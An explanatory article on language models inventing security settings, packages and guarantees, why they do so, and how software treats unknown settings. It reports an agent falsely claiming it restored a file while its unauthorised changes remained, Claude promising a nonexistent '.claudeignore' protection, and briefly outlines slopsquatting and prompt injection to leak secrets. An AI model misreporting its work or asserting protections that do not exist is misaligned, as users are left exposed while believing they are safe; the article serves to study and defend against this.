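# Hallucinated security controls and the false assurance they give users

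## What a hallucinated security control is

A hallucinated security control is a protection that a language model names, configures or reports as present when it does not exist or nobody put it in place. Suppose an administrator asks a model to write the password rules for a Linux server. Most lines in the resulting file are valid, but one, `check_userpass`, names a setting that the server's password software does not have. The server starts normally, and the administrator records the rule as enforced, although nothing enforces it. *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?* (Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu, 2025) gives `check_userpass` as an example of a name that the password software ignores.

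Such mistakes matter more in practice as people give models more of the work of building and protecting computer systems. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) trace the change from tools that completed a line of code, through chatbots that write code on request, to coding agents, which run commands, install software and edit files themselves. A coding agent can write an invented line straight into a system that is already in use, without a person having to copy it from a chatbot's answer.

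### Terms

A hallucinated security control is a protection invented by a language model, a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next, based on patterns in its training data. A hallucination is output that reads as fluent and plausible but has no basis in the input or in fact. *HalluJudge* (2026), a paper on automated code review, uses this definition and lists made-up functions and unfounded bug reports among the forms hallucination takes in software work. In one of its examples, a model invented a danger rather than a protection. While reviewing a change to a Java program, it warned of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through user input, although the changed lines contained no database query.

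A security control is any setting, function, component or rule meant to prevent, limit or detect harm to a system or its data. Many controls are configuration options, which are named settings in a configuration file, or flags, which are named switches added to a command. A package is reusable software that other programs build on. Developers install packages from a public index called a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript.

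False assurance is a user's belief that a protection is working when it is not. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) use the term differently, for output that presents a flawed or unverified solution in a highly authoritative tone. They found this pattern in 50 of the 547 coding-agent failures they confirmed from users' reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. An authoritative tone can lead a user into false assurance, but a line in a configuration file with no commentary around it can do so just as well.

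### Four kinds of invention

Invented settings and flags, such as `check_userpass`, are the plainest kind. The Register's *Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* (2026) describes a well-documented case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in a project file called `.env`. When asked how to keep such a file private, Claude recommended listing it in a second file named `.claudeignore` and said that Claude Code "will refuse to read any files matching patterns listed there". The reporters created the second file, listed `.env` in it, started Claude Code and asked for the contents of `.env`. Claude Code read the secrets. Anthropic now states in its documentation that a `.claudeignore` file has no effect.

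Models also invent functions, the named operations a program can call, and parameters, the named inputs a function takes. Al Hasan and Biswas separate "API hallucination", a call to a function or attribute that a real library does not contain, from "API misuse", in which the function is real but the code uses it wrongly, for instance with its inputs in the wrong order. They counted ten incidents of API hallucination and nine of API misuse. An otherwise correct call can also include an invented parameter. LintMyAI's *no-hallucinated-config-options*, a vendor's page for a code-checking rule, gives the JavaScript line `fetch('/api', { retry: 3, timeout: 5000 })`. The function `fetch`, which requests data from a server, has no parameter called `retry` or `timeout` and ignores both, so a programmer who meant to abandon a stalled request after five seconds has set no time limit.

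Models also invent packages. A model asked for code that reads YAML, a common format for configuration files, may tell the program to load `yaml_parser`, which *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), an essay by the software developer Andrew Nesbitt, gives as an example of a package name absent from PyPI. A YAML reader protects nothing, so an invented one is not strictly a security control, but it belongs to the subject because the model makes the same error and an attacker can register the unused name. Al Hasan and Biswas found one package hallucination among their 547 incidents, whereas Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create “Slopsquatting” Supply Chain Threat* reports that researchers who tested 16 models directly found that about a fifth of the recommended packages did not exist. These figures do not conflict, because the incidents come from complaints, and people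 complain only about what they notice and think worth reporting. Complaint counts are therefore a poor guide to how often models invent things.

The remaining kind is the invented guarantee, a claim that something is protected or that somebody has done the protective work. It may accompany an invented setting, as the promise about `.claudeignore` did, or stand alone. Rogers describes reporting a problem with nginx, a widely used web server program, to the owner of an affected system. The owner replied that the documentation was out of date and that a test had shown no such problem. When Rogers sent a recording of the fault, the owner admitted asking ChatGPT, which had contradicted the report, and ignoring the documentation because it looked old. ChatGPT had given false reassurance without adding a false line to any file. Coding agents also invent guarantees about their own work. In one incident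 that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, an agent reported that it had restored a configuration file while its unauthorised changes were still there.

### Missing protection and hostile code

Hallucinated controls and packages do harm in two ways. The one that looks more common is a missing protection, which requires no planning by an attacker. The server with the invented password rule is exactly as exposed as it was before the administrator asked for help, but the administrator now believes a rule is in force and has no reason to look for another. Claude Code does have a working way to block access to a file, but a developer who trusts `.claudeignore` is unlikely to look for it and may leave real passwords in the folder. The Register points out that outsiders could then use indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an agent will later read, to get the agent to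 pass on those secrets.

The other harm is that users install hostile code. In the attack Nesbitt describes, the attacker gives models a range of ordinary coding tasks, collects the nonexistent package names they generate, and registers those names on PyPI or npm with malicious code inside. If a developer with a similar task later gets one of those names from a model and runs the usual install command, the registry delivers the attacker's package.

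This practice is called slopsquatting. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested the word to Nesbitt in April 2025, and it spread after Nesbitt posted it with a short definition on the social network Mastodon. It combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering slight misspellings of well-known names (University of Wisconsin, *Informal discussion on 'slopsquatting' and package hallucination attacks*, 2025). By Nesbitt's account, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security had already documented the attack in 2023.

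A package hallucination is a reference to a package that was not in the registry when the model named it. A week later, an attacker may have registered a package under that name, with a description and a version number. A developer who then looks up the name will find it, and the install command will succeed. Official documentation can settle whether a setting is real, but a package's presence in the registry proves very little, so the developer has to check who published it and when.

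A single hallucination can also cause both harms. If a model recommends a made-up package for sanitizing user input and an attacker has registered that name, a program that uses the package leaves the input unsanitized and runs the attacker's code.

### Invented, limited and faulty controls

Many real controls also fail to protect people, and they are easy to confuse with invented ones. Claude Code provides examples of both, all of which involve keeping an agent away from a file.

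Anthropic does provide a control called a deny rule, a line such as `Read(./.env)` in the program's settings file. When The Register's reporters wrote such a rule, Claude Code refused to open the file. The rule works because the surrounding program enforces it, whatever text the model generates. Anthropic documents that the rule covers the agent's built-in file tools and the common commands that the program recognises, such as `cat` and `head`, but not a search command that reads every file in a folder without naming any of them, or a Python script that opens the file itself. Blocking those routes requires a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on every process.

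A written request is weaker still. *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes an instruction to ignore the secrets that its writer had put in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that the agent reads when it starts work. `CLAUDE.md` is a real feature, and its contents influence the model, but Anthropic states explicitly that such instructions shape what Claude tries to do and do not change what Claude Code allows.

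Deny rules have also had a bug, recorded in the public catalogue of software flaws as the CVE Program's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026). Before Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.7, Claude Code did not strictly enforce the rules when the agent reached a file through a symbolic link, a pointer that makes a file available under a second name. The Register ran its `.claudeignore` test on version 2.1.12, so this bug did not affect the result.

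The remedy depends on which of these a user has. An update repairs a faulty control, and a second measure can cover the gaps in a limited one. An invented control needs replacing, because there is nothing in the software to repair. The three can look alike from the outside, so a user who mistakes an invented control for a faulty one may wait a long time for a fix. For example, users filed bug reports asking Anthropic to make Claude Code obey `.claudeignore`, and The Register wrote that Claude "implements" the file, although Anthropic's documentation contradicts this.

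The line between invention and ordinary error is not always sharp either. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well coding agents write documentation for users, found fabricated content, such as made-up flags, in 6.1% of submissions and technical inaccuracies about real features in 36.6%. One agent wrote that a default behaviour of Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters of servers, applies to both new installations and upgrades. It applies to new installations, but software first installed with the previous version of Helm keeps the old behaviour unless the user switches. *DoGBench* classifies this as an inaccuracy because the feature exists, but acknowledges that it could reasonably be called a hallucination. A study that uses the wider definition will report a much higher rate of hallucination. The distinction matters less to the person affected, because a real protection that does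 not operate under their conditions leaves the system as exposed as an imaginary one would.

### When an invention becomes false assurance

An invented security control leads to false assurance when the software accepts it and nobody checks whether it works. A real control would protect the user, and a rejection or a check would show the user that there is no protection.

Acceptance is the least obvious of the three, because many people expect a computer to report an error when given invalid input. It often does, for example when someone misspells a command or tries to install a package that no registry holds. In silent acceptance, software reads a setting it does not recognise and carries on without an error. The same program can do both. Claude Code generally prints a warning at startup when a deny rule names a tool that does not exist. But it accepts a rule such as `Write(docs/**)`, which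 looks like a ban on writing to the `docs` folder, and never applies it, because it checks file access only against rules that begin with `Edit` or `Read`.

Invented packages and guarantees meet this condition in different ways. An invented package fails to install until someone, in this case the attacker, registers its name. No software checks a guarantee written in ordinary prose, so only a person can find that it is false.

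Reading the file back is not enough to check a control, because it only confirms that the invented line is there. A negative test, which is a deliberate attempt to do what the control should block, exposes the invention. The Register's reporters ran one when they asked Claude Code for the contents of a file it had supposedly been barred from reading. The equivalent for the password rule is to try setting a password that the rule should reject.

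Somebody is probably less likely to do this as agents take on more of the work. Jha and colleagues define six levels of autonomy, from zero to five, by what a person still approves. At level two, a developer sees every set of changes before accepting it, and at level three, the developer approves individual commands or risky steps. At level four, the developer reviews only the finished result, which may be a running application that contains the invented setting. Many people now building software this way have little programming experience and would struggle to recognise a false setting even if an agent showed it to them.

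False assurance requires all three conditions, so it must be rarer than invention itself, and any numerical estimate has to account for each condition. But people pass advice on, so one unchecked answer can reach many others. In April 2026, people were still suggesting `.claudeignore` as a way to keep Claude Code out of a secrets file. The writer who had put instructions in `CLAUDE.md` had heard this among several suggestions and doubted that the feature existed.

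## Why models invent names and settings

A language model writes a package name or a setting the way it writes any other text, piece by piece. The pieces, known as tokens, are often fragments of words. DEEPSEEK, for example, may become the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, an illustration from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far, and the program running the model picks one. The probability of a whole name is the product of these steps:

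p(w₁…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

No step in this calculation looks the name up anywhere.

### How a plausible name can refer to nothing

Suppose a user asks how to install Protocol Buffers, Google's format for exchanging data between programs, and the model has written `pip install`, the command that fetches a Python package. `google` is a likely next word, because Python code refers to the format as `google.protobuf`. A hyphen is likely after that, since many package names contain one, and then `protobuf`. The result is `google-protobuf`, which *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives as an example of a hallucinated Python package. The real package is `protobuf`. Catching the error would require comparing the name, as it is generated, with PyPI's list of more than 700,000 packages, and ordinary generation does not do this.

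A model can invent names that follow the naming rules, because it can learn a rule without learning which names exist. Packages for the programming language Go usually have a web address as their name, most often one on GitHub. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that code models followed this convention, yet more than half of the GitHub addresses they generated were hallucinated. A model can learn the convention from thousands of names, but it has to learn separately whether each address exists.

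A model can also invent names in a subject where it can give correct ones. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes a request for packages that work with a weather centre's software. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, listed real and nonexistent packages together. The paper attributes this to the model's unreliable boundary between valid names and plausible ones. That explanation is an interpretation of an example, but it fits the Go result.

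Models also invent some names by chance. They usually pick each token partly at random to vary the text, and an unlucky pick can turn a real name into a false one. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested this by making models always take the most probable token. The share of hallucinated Python packages, averaged over the models, fell from 24.7% to 19.3%. Most of the inventions therefore occur even without randomness, because the most probable tokens themselves form a false name.

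### Where the wrong names come from

A Python program loads code by its module name, which may differ from the name of the package that a developer installs. The invented package looks like a copy of `google.protobuf`, which is a correct module name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) suggests that several models learn the same mistake from tutorials that refer to a package by its module name. This remains a conjecture, because nobody has traced an invented name back to such tutorials. The mismatch can also mislead researchers. Earlier versions of the study counted some correct import lines as inventions, and fixing this removed 26 Python names from the list that all five tested models had supposedly invented.

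**Models may extend real naming patterns too far.** On npm, a package name can begin with a scope, a prefix that belongs to one organisation. Ember, a web application framework, uses scoped names such as `@ember/service` for modules inside its main package. That name is correct in code that loads the module, but npm has no package of that name to install. Churilov lists four Ember names that all five models produced and proposes that the models applied the scoped pattern to package installs. Some of these cases may be correct code, however, because the study collected names from loading lines as well as install commands and corrected for valid loading lines only in Python.

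Models can invent names by merging or altering real ones. `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod` are real tools for rewriting JavaScript code, and a model that joins parts of the two can produce `react-codeshift`, which is neither. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of packages for the programming language Rust, found that 86.48% of invented names were within five single-character changes of the nearest real name. Missing or misused hyphens were a prominent pattern. In earlier work on Python and JavaScript, nearly half of the invented names were six or more changes away.

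These distances don't establish how the model arrived at the names. In a large registry, almost any short name resembles a registered one. Churilov found 81 of 104 invented names within two changes of a registered package and concluded that a distance of two "says little". The measure also compares each invented name with one real name at a time, so it cannot identify a name made by merging two.

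**Models may use private names as if they were official ones.** Terraform, a tool that creates cloud servers and networks from text files, accepts only the arguments (named settings) defined for each type of resource. Companies often wrap these resources in modules, which are reusable blocks of Terraform code whose variables the company can name as it likes. For example, a module might have a variable `enable_encryption` that switches on several official settings. Public code that uses the module would contain the line `enable_encryption = true`, and a model that has seen enough such lines may write one directly into an official storage resource, which has no such argument. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of training data a "likely cause" of invented arguments, but the study did not examine the training data or vary it.

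**Options that changed after training.** Software keeps changing after a model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from. OpenSSH, the standard program for remote login to servers, retired its `UsePrivilegeSeparation` option in 2017 and made the protection permanent, but old guides still tell administrators to set it. A model also cannot have learned the names of options added after its cutoff, so it may guess them.

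Nekrasov and colleagues tested whether outdated knowledge explains these errors. They took the 326 unsupported arguments in Terraform files written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and searched for each in the change history of the software that connects Terraform to Amazon's cloud. Only 17 (5.2%) had been deprecated, meaning marked for removal, so outdated knowledge explains few of the errors. The researchers classified the other 309 as hallucinated. That category is probably too broad, because it includes every unsupported argument without a deprecation notice, and a real argument written in the wrong place would be counted as hallucinated.

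Outdated knowledge mattered more in files that Terraform accepted. Of 42 errors in which a valid file didn't do what the user had asked, 10 involved an outdated or deprecated resource. Terraform keeps accepting deprecated items for a time, so a check for invalid names misses them.

Sometimes the false name comes from the user. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) separates "induced" hallucinations, where the request names a nonexistent package and the model uses it, from "natural" ones, where the model supplies the name unprompted.

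### Why a model answers instead of admitting doubt

All of these routes lead to a plausible wrong name, but a model could still reply that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, attribute hallucination in general to how models first learn and how developers test them.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to match the probabilities of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every statement in the text is true. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and in which the model "accepts" a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a lower limit:

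error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the true frequencies at the chosen cutoff. Both subtracted terms are usually small after pretraining. A model that misjudged 20% of the test statements would therefore generate errors at least about 40% of the time.

Models rarely misjudge spelling and grammar because both follow patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The form of a package name follows patterns, as grammar does, but whether the package exists is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday. Kalai and colleagues did not test packages or settings, so this comparison is an inference. The later journal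 version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that models often invent references to books and articles, even though these tend to appear many times in training text. It suggests that this happens because a neural network stores a list of titles less reliably than a database does, and the same may be true of a list of packages.

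Developers then train the model further to make it more useful and truthful. According to Kalai and colleagues, models still invent things after this stage because the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. A model with even a 5% chance of being right then averages 0.05 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining.

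Their remedy is to charge t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the question. The average score for answering becomes:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 95% confidence |
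|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2. Its formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) credits the rule to C. K. Chow, who published in 1970 on when a recognition system should decline to answer.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and scores only if its repair passes a set of automated checks. Such a test may penalize an invented security setting even less than a wrong fact, because the repair still earns full marks if the software ignores the setting and no check depends on it.

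The 2026 paper adds an experiment with four leading models and 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, in one case from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the same method improved every model's score at every penalty tried. The experiment shows that scoring affects which methods look good, but it doesn't establish that scoring causes hallucination, because no model was trained under different scoring.

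### Objections to the incentive account

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put the causal claim to a harder test, using invented citations. Across 900 questions, fabrication rose from 4.8% in models before the later stages of training to 56.7% after them. Asking for citations also raised it sharply in the further-trained models. Both results fit the incentive account, but Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. Models trained to follow instructions may supply a citation because someone asks for one, and they could invent a setting for the same reason when a user asks for "the flag that disables remote access". Naboulsi concludes that the causal claim is possible but unproven, and that settling it would require changing the reward during training.

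*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the account more completely. It attributes the problem to the models' design, since they track patterns in text and have no means of determining whether a statement is true. On this view, better scoring cannot teach a model when to abstain, because "I don't know" would be one more learned phrase. The experiment by Kalai and colleagues counts against the absolute form of this claim. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, and disagreement between two answers helped to identify errors, so their output carries some information about its own reliability. But that information is poor. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the extra precaution and would have done better by never answering.

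*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) shows mathematically that in certain fields, where no program can settle every question, a system that must always answer will sometimes be wrong. This has little bearing on invented packages because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a registry is a finite list, and a program can check whether a name is on it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

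Other objections concern the remedy. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes that a test with a wrong answer key will penalise a model that rightly abstains, whatever the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. An administrator who asks for a firewall setting does not add that a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good, so a model that has learned to abstain only when a question states the penalty may still guess.

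## What software does with a setting it does not recognise

Whether a guessed setting leads to false assurance depends partly on how the program responds to it. The table lists the five main responses. A default is the value a program uses when nobody has set one.

| Response to an unknown or invalid setting | What the user sees | What applies afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start, or reject the change | An error, often with a line number | No new settings |
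| Warn and continue | A message on the screen or in a log | The valid lines, and defaults for the rest |
| Ignore silently | Nothing | The valid lines, and defaults for the rest |
| Discard the whole file | An unclear error, or nothing | Defaults only |
| Store the value as free text | The value, whenever the user looks it up | The valid lines, and defaults for the rest |

### Programs that refuse

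OpenSSH's server program, `sshd`, rejects option names it does not recognise. If an administrator adds an invented line such as `BlockPasswordGuessing yes` to its configuration file and restarts it, `sshd` prints "Bad configuration option" with the line number and exits. The web server nginx also fails to start if its configuration contains an invented setting, and gives the message "unknown directive". Terraform reports an unsupported argument as an error before it creates or changes anything in the cloud.

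Programming languages differ too. Python raises an error when code passes a named argument that the function does not define, unless the function is written to accept any name. JavaScript functions often take their options as a single object and read only the entries they support, which is why `fetch` ignores an invented `timeout` option. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with stricter checks, can report the invented option before the program runs.

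Software that rejects an unknown setting can still leave its user misinformed. nginx can reload its settings while running, and if the new file contains an unknown directive, it keeps using the old settings. The website stays up, so an administrator who overlooks the error may think the new rules are in force. Python raises its error only when the program reaches the faulty line, which may be in code that runs only in a rare emergency.

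Strictness can also vary within one program. When a user supplies a value for a variable that the configuration files do not declare, Terraform stops with an error if the value came from the command line, prints a warning if it came from a file of values, and does neither if it came from an environment variable. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program as it starts.

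### Warnings and silence

Linux programs check passwords and logins through Pluggable Authentication Modules (PAM), a set of small components with their own settings. One of them locks an account after repeated wrong passwords. Its settings reader, *faillock config* (Mraz and Pedrosa, 2022), compares each name in the configuration file with the twelve it supports. If none matches, it logs "Unknown option" with the name and moves on to the next line.

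Another module stops people from reusing old passwords. Its settings reader, *pwhistory config* (Pedrosa, 2022), instead searches the file for five names, such as `remember`, which sets how many old passwords to block, and never examines any other line. An administrator who wrote `history_size = 24` would get no message, and the module would go on blocking the default of 10 old passwords. Ignoring the line takes no extra code, because a program that looks up only the names it needs cannot detect any others.

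Both modules log an error if a real setting has an invalid value, such as a word where a number belongs. However, the password-history module does not report a setting name it does not recognise.

Programs usually look up environment variables by name. An administrator can set `DISABLE_REMOTE_LOGIN=1` in a session on any Linux server, and the operating system will pass it to every program started from that session. If no program looks for that name, the variable has no effect and produces no error.

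A website can send a Content-Security-Policy, a list of rules about which scripts and other content the browser may load. Browsers skip any rule whose name they do not recognise, so that a site can adopt a new rule while older browsers still enforce the rest. A policy containing only an invented `block-inline-scripts` rule would therefore block nothing. The browser may print a warning in its developer console, but most visitors never open the console, and the site's owner has to open it to see the warning.

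A warning about an unrecognised setting helps only if somebody reads it. PAM's password-quality module, which rejects weak new passwords, logs "unknown or broken option" when the configuration line that loads it contains an option it does not recognise. In 2013 a bug made the module fail to recognise a valid option, `minclass=4`, which requires a password to mix four types of character. Vladimir (2013), in *Invalid parsing pam_pwquality module parameters*, reported that the system log contained the warning and that the module was ignoring password restrictions. The maintainer, Tomas Mraz, replied, "I wonder why such dire bug was not noticed earlier," though the report does not establish how long the bug had existed.

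People also put real option names in the wrong place. Red Hat's support article *Error* describes the same warning after an administrator set up the password-quality module from a published security guide. The unknown option was `remember=12`, which is valid in the password-history module. If a model makes this mistake, the option is real, but the password-quality module gives the user no more protection than it would with an invented one.

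### Strict, Warn and Ignore in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers, can respond to an unrecognised field in three ways, and the sender of the request chooses which. Users send it a text file of named fields that describe what they want. Suppose a model writes `runAsNonRootUser: true` to stop a program from running with full administrator rights, when the real field is `runAsNonRoot`. In Strict mode, the server rejects the request (Kubernetes, 2023). In Warn mode, it accepts the request without the restriction and returns a warning, and in Ignore mode it does not check the fields.

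`kubectl` uses Strict by default, but controllers, the automated programs that keep a cluster in its intended state, use Warn. An invented field that would cause an error in `kubectl` can therefore be accepted when a controller submits it, and a person is less likely to see the warning.

`kubectl` used to check fields on the user's own machine. The check had to be lenient because its list of valid fields was incomplete, and developers did not want it to reject files that might be correct. Kubernetes' *KEP-2885*, a design proposal, moved the check to the server and made strict checking the default for `kubectl`. If the server does not support this, strict mode falls back to the less reliable check on the user's machine, and warn mode behaves like ignore, "silently dropping any unknown or duplicate fields", according to the documentation for Cake, a build tool with an add-on for running `kubectl`.

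### Values that software stores but never uses

Kubernetes also lets users define new types of object. In an example from KodeKloud, a training site, a file contains `color: blue`, a field that the type does not declare, and Kubernetes removes the field before storing the object. A user who later displays the object can see that the field is missing. But whoever defines the type can reserve part of it for free-form data, and Kubernetes keeps whatever it receives in that part.

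PostgreSQL, a widely used database, also accepts some settings it does not recognise. It rejects unknown one-part names but generally accepts unknown two-part names, the form that extensions (add-ons to the database) use for settings such as `pgaudit.log`. Applications use these undefined names to store their own values. A user can therefore run `SET security.block_logins = on`, query the value and get back `on`, although the setting blocks nobody.

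PostgreSQL's developers have narrowed this gap. An extension can reserve a prefix for its setting names, but the database used to accept nonexistent names with that prefix without any message. *Warning on SET of nonexisting setting with a prefix reserved by an extension* (Eisentraut) added a warning. *Rethink handling of settings with a prefix reserved by an extension* (Lane) then replaced it with an error. Lane argued that the database already rejected unknown one-part names and should reject these too.

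Cloud services can also store a setting that has no effect. Terraform rejects arguments it does not recognise on a storage resource, but most resources also accept tags, which are free-text labels for sorting and billing. A tag `encrypted = "true"` passes Terraform's checks and appears beside the resource in the cloud provider's console, but it does not encrypt anything. Stored values may be the most convincing kind of invented setting, because a user who looks one up finds the value the model gave.

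### The password-policy experiment

Vaidya and colleagues tested seven models on writing `pwquality.conf`, the settings file for PAM's password-quality module. The libpwquality library reads this file. The researchers gave each model password policies in plain English and had it write five files per policy, then repeated the test with a link to the official manual page in the prompt. They compared each file with a correct version they had written by hand, and treated any missing setting as if it had its default value.

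OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini did best, averaging less than one invented setting per file. Cohere's model invented the most. Bloom, an older open model, invented none, but only because it returned blank files. It still scored full marks for accuracy on two of the policies, because the default settings already met every rule that the file could enforce. The accuracy score is therefore a poor measure of how useful a model's files are.

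The link to the manual had mixed effects. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and Llama 3 invented slightly fewer settings with it, while o3-mini, Gemini and Cohere invented more, and Cohere's increase was large. This is weak evidence about whether reading documentation helps, because the paper describes the method both as supplying a link and as embedding the documentation in the prompt. A link provides very little information to a model that cannot open web pages.

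The number of invented settings also varied with the policy. One policy stated the default settings in plain English. The other was a long set of requirements, most of which `pwquality.conf` cannot express, such as a ban on storing password hints. On average the models invented more settings for the long policy, and Llama 3 invented the most, but Gemini and o3-mini invented slightly fewer for it than for the other policy. Asking for a rule that the software cannot enforce may well lead a model to invent a name, but the two policies also differed in length and style, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

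These seven models are old. Bloom dates from 2022 and the newest, o3-mini, from early 2025, so their error counts do not show how often current models invent settings. The password software's response is more durable evidence because it does not depend on which model wrote the file.

The experiment's most damaging errors involved real settings. When the researchers set `minlen`, the minimum password length, to text instead of a number, the first attempt to change a password failed with "Authentication token manipulation error". On the next attempt, the module accepted a new password but applied its defaults and ignored the entire file, including the valid lines. One of those lines required at least two new characters in each new password, but the module required only one.

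In three of its five files for one policy, Cohere's model left out the equals sign, writing `minlen 8` instead of `minlen=8`. Vaidya and colleagues conclude that the policy would not have been enforced in those cases. The library's source code casts some doubt on this conclusion. Fedora's *changeset 5ddae9e5552f in /srv/hg/libpwquality* (2011) changed the parser, the part of the program that reads the file. The new code skips any spaces and at most one equals sign before reading the value, so it appears to accept `minlen 8`.

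Versions of the library have differed in how they handle spaces around the equals sign. In *pwquality.conf Whitespace*, a Red Hat mailing-list message, an administrator reported that the library enforced `minlen = 14` but not `minlen=14`, although the manual stated that spaces made no difference. Bailey (2015), in *Brittle configuration file for pam_pwquality*, reported the fault in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, and Red Hat closed the report with a fix in April 2018. Until then, a line that followed the manual could leave a server without the minimum-length rule. Vaidya and colleagues do not name the version they tested, so their results may not hold on every system.

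### Whether the library ignores invented names

Vaidya and colleagues observed that the module ignores an invented name such as `check_userpass` but still enforces the valid lines around it. The library's documentation and code neither confirm nor refute this. Arch Linux's *PWQUALITY.CONF(5)*, the manual page that the researchers gave their models, describes a simple format of names and values. The library checks names against a fixed table. Fedora (2016) added the real option `usercheck` to this table, but `check_userpass` is not in it.

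The library's public header file, which lists what other programs can use, defines one error code for an unknown setting and another for a bad number. The sample program in Arch Linux's *PWQUALITY(3)*, the manual for programmers, stops with an error if the library fails to read its configuration. But an error code affects the user only if the library returns it for an unknown setting and the calling program acts on it.

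The module might also log a message and continue, as it does for unknown options on the line that loads it. The observation by Vaidya and colleagues is the best direct evidence available, and it supports the claim that a file with an invented name can keep working. They do not mention checking the system log, however, so it does not establish that the module accepts the invented name without logging a message.

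### What an ignored line costs

Vaidya and colleagues treat ignored settings as harmless. They argue that a file whose real settings are all correct behaves exactly the same with or without a few invented ones. That comparison is right, provided the module does ignore the extra lines. But in an earlier table they describe fabricated entries as risky and warn that PAM may reject them.

The comparison leaves out why the line was invented. A model usually writes a setting because the user asked for a rule. If an invented name replaces a real one, the rule is missing and the user gets whatever the default provides. Apart from `check_userpass`, the invented lines in this table are illustrations.

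| What the user asked for | Line in the file | Real control | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No username in the password | `check_userpass = 1` | `usercheck`, on by default | The rule, by luck |
| At least 14 characters | `min_length = 14` | `minlen`, 8 by default | A weaker rule |
| No more than three identical characters in a row | `max_repeated_chars = 3` | `maxrepeat`, off by default | No rule |
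| No reuse of the last 12 passwords | `remember = 12` | `remember`, in the password-history module | No rule, unless that module is also running |

The paper's example may therefore have done no harm. If `check_userpass` was meant to ban passwords containing the username, the real check, `usercheck`, was already running, as Debian's *PWQUALITY.CONF(5)* lists it as enabled by default. The administrator would have the expected protection but would credit the wrong setting for it. That could matter later, for instance if someone switched off `usercheck` believing that `check_userpass` covered the same risk.

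The study's accuracy score would catch some of these losses. If a model wrote `min_length = 14`, the researchers' program would find `minlen` missing, assume the default of 8 and mark the answer wrong. The score would not catch the missing rule on password reuse, because the hand-written answers leave out anything that `pwquality.conf` cannot enforce. A user who asked for that rule would still believe the file contained it.

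### The case for strict parsing

A strict parser rejects any setting name it does not recognise. An unknown name is usually a mistake, whether a typing error, an option from another version, a line in the wrong file or a name invented by a model. In each case, the setting will not have its intended effect. An immediate error makes the mistake easy to fix because it identifies the line while the user is still working on it. A coding agent can read the same error and look for the real setting. The developers of PostgreSQL and Kubernetes chose stricter handling after experience with lenient handling. They made the change before coding agents were in common use, when human mistakes were the main concern.

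The strongest practical objection to rejecting unknown settings is that a file written for a new release may contain options that an older release lacks, and a strict program will refuse the whole file over one of them. If that program is `sshd`, administrators may be unable to log in to repair it. Browser makers cannot ask every visitor to update at once, so they have good reason to skip unknown security rules and enforce the others. `sshd` itself makes an exception for retired options such as `UsePrivilegeSeparation`, logging a notice and starting anyway.

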